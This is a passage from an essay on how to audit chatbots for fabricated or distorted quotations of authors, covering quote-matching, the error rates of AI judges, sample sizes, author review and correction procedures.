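| Only "In the two lakes I studied, the trout returned after the dam came down" | 0 | 1.00 | Exact but cut short; a reviewer sees the missing warning |
| "Every dam removal helps trout" | 0 | 1.00 | Exact but inside quotation marks in her paper; a reviewer sees that another ecologist said it |
| "Dams kill trout" | 2 | 0.33 | No close match; a reviewer confirms that it is fabricated |

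The harmless alteration and the reversal have the same similarity, so no cut-off can separate them. Topaz and colleagues used a similar method to match paper titles. They normalised case and punctuation, accepted titles with a similarity of at least 0.90 as candidates, and reviewed each one by hand. Without manual review, a cut-off of 0.90 would accept Lind's sentence with "not" removed.

If the program doesn't find a quotation, the auditors should first check that they have the complete source. The words may come from an appendix or a later edition. The auditors should separately count answers that quote Lind without naming a source, since the quotation rule requires a source.

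### When a model judges the paraphrases

Checking paraphrases takes much longer. Journalists in the EBU study said a single answer could take them several hours to check. Auditors therefore often use a second model as a judge. For example, *Faithful by Design* (2026) used a small entailment model to score 1,800 summaries of clinical trials. The paper counted a sentence as supported if the model assigned a probability above 0.5 that the trial record entailed it.

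Even a good judge raises many false alarms when distortions are rare. Suppose 4% of 1,000 summaries are distorted, and a judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 36 of the 40 distorted summaries and 48 of the 960 sound ones. Only 36 of its 84 flags are right, or about 43%:

share of flags that are right = (0.04 × 0.90) ÷ (0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.05) ≈ 0.43

Such a judge is still useful, because people can read 84 summaries instead of 1,000. But if the auditors published the share of flagged summaries as the error rate, they would report 8.4% instead of 4%. They can correct for this if they know how often the judge is wrong:

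true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that is (0.084 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), which again gives 4%. The corrected figure is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were really 6%, the same 84 flags would imply that only 2.9% of the summaries were distorted. The auditors therefore have to measure the judge's errors on summaries that people have already checked.

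The false-alarm rate can matter more than the detection rate. *C2-Faith* (2026) measured both for judges that look for faulty steps in a model's reasoning, a different task from judging summaries. The table applies those rates to 1,000 summaries, 40 of them distorted.

| Judge | Errors caught | False alarms | Summaries flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 5% | 84 | 43% |
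| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 137 | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 322 | 12% |

DeepSeek caught the most errors, but a reviewer would have to read more than twice as many summaries as with o4-mini to find one more distortion.

#### How accurate the judges are

A judge needs to see the source. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested three judges with and without it. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. With the source, the judges scored between 0.775 and 0.795. Without it, none scored above 0.587, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. If 4% of summaries are distorted, and a judge that scores 0.795 has the same error rate on faulty and sound summaries, only about 14% of its flags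 would be right.

Given only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judges found almost as many errors as they did with all of it. Using excerpts would save money on long papers, but the judges could miss omissions. If Lind had put her warning in the last section of her paper, a program that selected passages similar to the summary might leave it out, and the judges couldn't detect that the summary had omitted it.

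Kumar and colleagues also tried a small entailment model. It did as well as a language model on answers that stayed close to their sources, but scored 0.522 on summaries that paraphrased them, barely better than guessing. This is a reason to be cautious about *Faithful by Design*, which relied on a model of this kind.

Scholarly citations are even harder to check. Huang and colleagues call a citation that misstates its source a quotation error, even if it contains no quotation marks. They tested how well models classify claims as supported, contradicted or impossible to tell, using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over the three categories. The best model scored about 87% on simple claims written for research, but the best scores on 222 real citations from leading journals were only around 50%. No model reached 30% on the category that contained the misstated citations.

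Before any special training, one small model marked 87% of the simple claims as supported. It accepted a claim about sudden infant deaths because the abstract was on the same subject, though it didn't contain the claim's figures. A model that judged this way would approve almost any summary of Lind that mentioned trout and dams. Most of the models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better, but auditors shouldn't assume that they do.

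In *Averaging Bias*, a good judge disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, and a weaker one on up to 29%. Each summary had about five sentences, so if the errors are independent, even the good judge would get at least one sentence wrong in roughly half of the summaries.

Newer models used as judges agree with people fairly well on simple material. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, had models turn lists of facts into sentences, and people rated the results from 1 to 5. On texts set aside for testing, Claude Opus 5 gave the same rating as the people 70% of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so 48% of the time.

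The choice of judge also changed the study's main result. Some of the facts were deliberately false to test whether models correct what they should only report. Llama 4 Scout did this when the input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, writing the real year, 1620, instead. But Kimi K3, the judge that Kochelka and colleagues trusted more, rated sentences based on false facts only 0.05 points lower than those based on true ones, while DeepSeek put the difference at 0.18. Auditors who used only DeepSeek could easily have overestimated how often models override unusual claims like Lind's.

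For these reasons, auditors should use a judge only to select summaries for people to read. They should also read a random sample of the summaries it passed, to estimate how many distortions it missed. In the EBU study, project teams rechecked every significant problem that a journalist reported, which removed false alarms but could not catch problems the journalists had overlooked.

### How many quotations to check

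The size of the sample depends on how precise the result has to be. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, the auditors need about this many quotations:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

If about 2% of quotations are fabricated and the auditors want to estimate that rate to within one percentage point, they need to check about 750 quotations (3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.0001).

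An audit can find no fabricated quotations even when a chatbot sometimes produces them. If 1% of its quotations were fabricated, a sample of 300 would contain none about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). So auditors who find none in 300 quotations can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For a sample of n quotations with none fabricated, this upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ n.

These formulas assume that the errors are independent, but a chatbot that has misread a page may misquote it several times in one answer. If each answer contains five quotations and the correlation between their errors is 0.2, the sample has to be 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as large, or about 1,350. Topaz and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by calculating their margins of error from whole passages instead of single responses.

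Comparing chatbots also requires more data. Auditors need about 1,140 quotations from each chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting that one fabricates 2% of its quotations and another 4%. Copilot's 4% in the EBU study comes from 8 answers out of 190, so the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 8%.

The auditors also have to choose which authors to ask about. A sample drawn from popular questions would contain many politicians and hardly any ecologists. Since models remember famous texts better, this sample would probably make the chatbot look more accurate than it is for someone like Lind. A separate sample of 750 quotations from little-known authors would avoid this problem.

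### Asking the authors

Lind could spot the missing warning in a summary of her paper within a minute, while a stranger would have to read the paper first. In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this advantage by having nine fiction writers rate summaries of their own short stories by GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2. The writers needed 5 to 10 minutes per story, while the researchers needed 60 to 90. All 25 stories were unpublished, so the models couldn't have learned about them in training.

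The writers noticed errors about what a story implied. In one story, the narrator says "The cold settled into me" on a mountain top. The writer meant that the narrator died, but the summary reported that the narrator had decided to stay there. Writers also complained that the models had copied distinctive phrases without quotation marks.

On average, the writers gave 27% of the summaries the top mark for faithfulness, while Claude, acting as an automated judge, gave it to 85%. These models are almost three years old, so the figures don't describe current ones, but the gap is large enough that auditors should compare any new judge's marks with those of real authors before relying on it.

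Authors have biases of their own. Writers in the study also marked individual errors, and the summaries they gave the top score for analysis still averaged more than one marked error of analysis. One writer was delighted that a summary "did analysis that even I—the writer—hadn't done". A scientist might likewise approve of a summary that makes her results sound more important than they are. That would be a serious problem for an audit, because overgeneralization is one of the most common faults in summaries of science.

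An author may also judge a summary by what she meant rather than what she published. The writers could give a summary the top mark for analysis only if it touched on themes they had hoped to communicate. That criterion is sensible for fiction, but under the norm a summary should be judged only against the published text.

The auditors can limit both problems by asking the author to point to the passage that the summary misstates. A second expert should mark the same summary without seeing the author's marks, and a third can settle disagreements. Recent papers that the model hasn't seen in training would be best, if their authors agree to let a company's software process them.

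### Weighing errors and comparing them with people's

Reviewers should weight each error by how much it changes what the author would be held responsible for saying, because a simple error count treats writing "that" for "this" the same as dropping a "not". They could give 1 point for a change of wording that keeps the meaning, 3 for a change to the scope or certainty of a claim, and 10 for a reversed view or an invented statement that could damage the author's reputation. The EBU's journalists used a different test, sorting problems into "some" and "significant" depending on whether they could materially mislead the reader.

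Suppose an audit gives 1 error point for a harmless change to a quotation and 10 for a dropped "not". A chatbot that makes ten harmless changes in 100 quotations scores 10, while one that drops "not" from two of 100 scores 20, although it made fewer errors. The weights are a matter of opinion, and even a harmless misquotation breaks the quotation rule, so the auditors should publish the unweighted counts as well.

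The auditors should also mix in human summaries of the same papers, at the same length, without telling reviewers who wrote which. Reviewers can be kept from knowing this, at least partly. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues found that reviewers mistook a substantial share of ChatGPT's medical abstracts for human ones, though they described ChatGPT's abstracts as vaguer and more formulaic.

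### Testing what people actually use

A language model and the chatbot built on it can behave differently, because the chatbot adds search, hidden instructions and perhaps a copyright filter. Topaz and colleagues warn that products with search may give different results from the models they tested. Auditors should therefore put the same questions to the model alone, to the model with the source pasted in, and to the public product with its ordinary settings. If the model quotes Lind correctly from a pasted paper but the product misquotes her, the cause is probably the search or the company's instructions.

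The EBU tested the free versions of assistants with default settings, which is what most people use. But many broadcasters that normally block AI companies from reading their websites lifted the blocks for the test, so the results show how assistants treat articles they can open. Ordinary users may get answers based on second-hand accounts, and those answers could well be worse. A new audit should also test with the blocks in place.

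Products also change quickly. The EBU collected answers in May and June 2025. By the time it published the results that October, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. Auditors should record the date and version for every answer, repeat the test after each major update, and keep some questions secret so that companies can't train on them.

### Who runs audits and what companies publish

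The broadcasters' study is the closest existing example of such an audit. It took 271 journalists to review 2,709 answers to the main questions. When the EBU announced the study, it called independent monitoring essential and said its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the EBU also called for enforceable accountability from AI companies for the accuracy of news.

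Other outside tests cover parts of the problem. University researchers have measured invented references and overgeneralized summaries, and Vectara ranks models by how often they add unsupported claims. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test in which NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots did better, but the test measured whether they challenged false stories, not whether they reported authors correctly.

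Developers publish test results when they release new models, usually in documents called system cards. OpenAI's 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini included error rates on questions about public figures. Google DeepMind runs a public ranking called FACTS Grounding, which uses several models to judge whether answers agree with a supplied document. Both tests are relevant to the rule, but neither counts false quotations. A developer could add that count with little extra work, since it already has the models and a program can do most of the checking.

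### A way for authors to get errors corrected

An audit estimates how often a chatbot misreports authors in general, but Lind also needs a way to correct the chatbot's errors about her. The EBU points out that news organizations also make mistakes but have procedures for acknowledging and correcting them, and it wants AI assistants to be equally accountable. In the EU, data protection law already lets people demand that organizations correct inaccurate personal data. This could cover a false statement about what Lind wrote, although it is unclear how a company would have to correct a model.

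A company could provide a form on which Lind gives the product, the date, the question, the answer and the passage of her paper that the answer misstates. Requiring the passage would also let the company quickly reject complaints about criticism that doesn't misstate anything.

The company shouldn't dismiss a complaint just because the chatbot answers correctly when an employee tries the question. If the error appears in 10% of answers, an employee who asks ten times will miss it about a third of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), but one who asks 50 times will almost always find it. Once the company confirms the error, it can block the false quotation and make sure its search finds Lind's paper. It should also add the question to the tests it runs before releasing the next model.

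Blocking the quotation doesn't help people who have already read it. If the company stores conversations, a program could search them for the false quotation and add a correction for those users, without showing Lind anyone's conversation. The company should also publish how many complaints it received, how many it upheld, how long the corrections took and how often the errors came back. Outside auditors could repeat the questions from upheld complaints to check whether the corrections worked.
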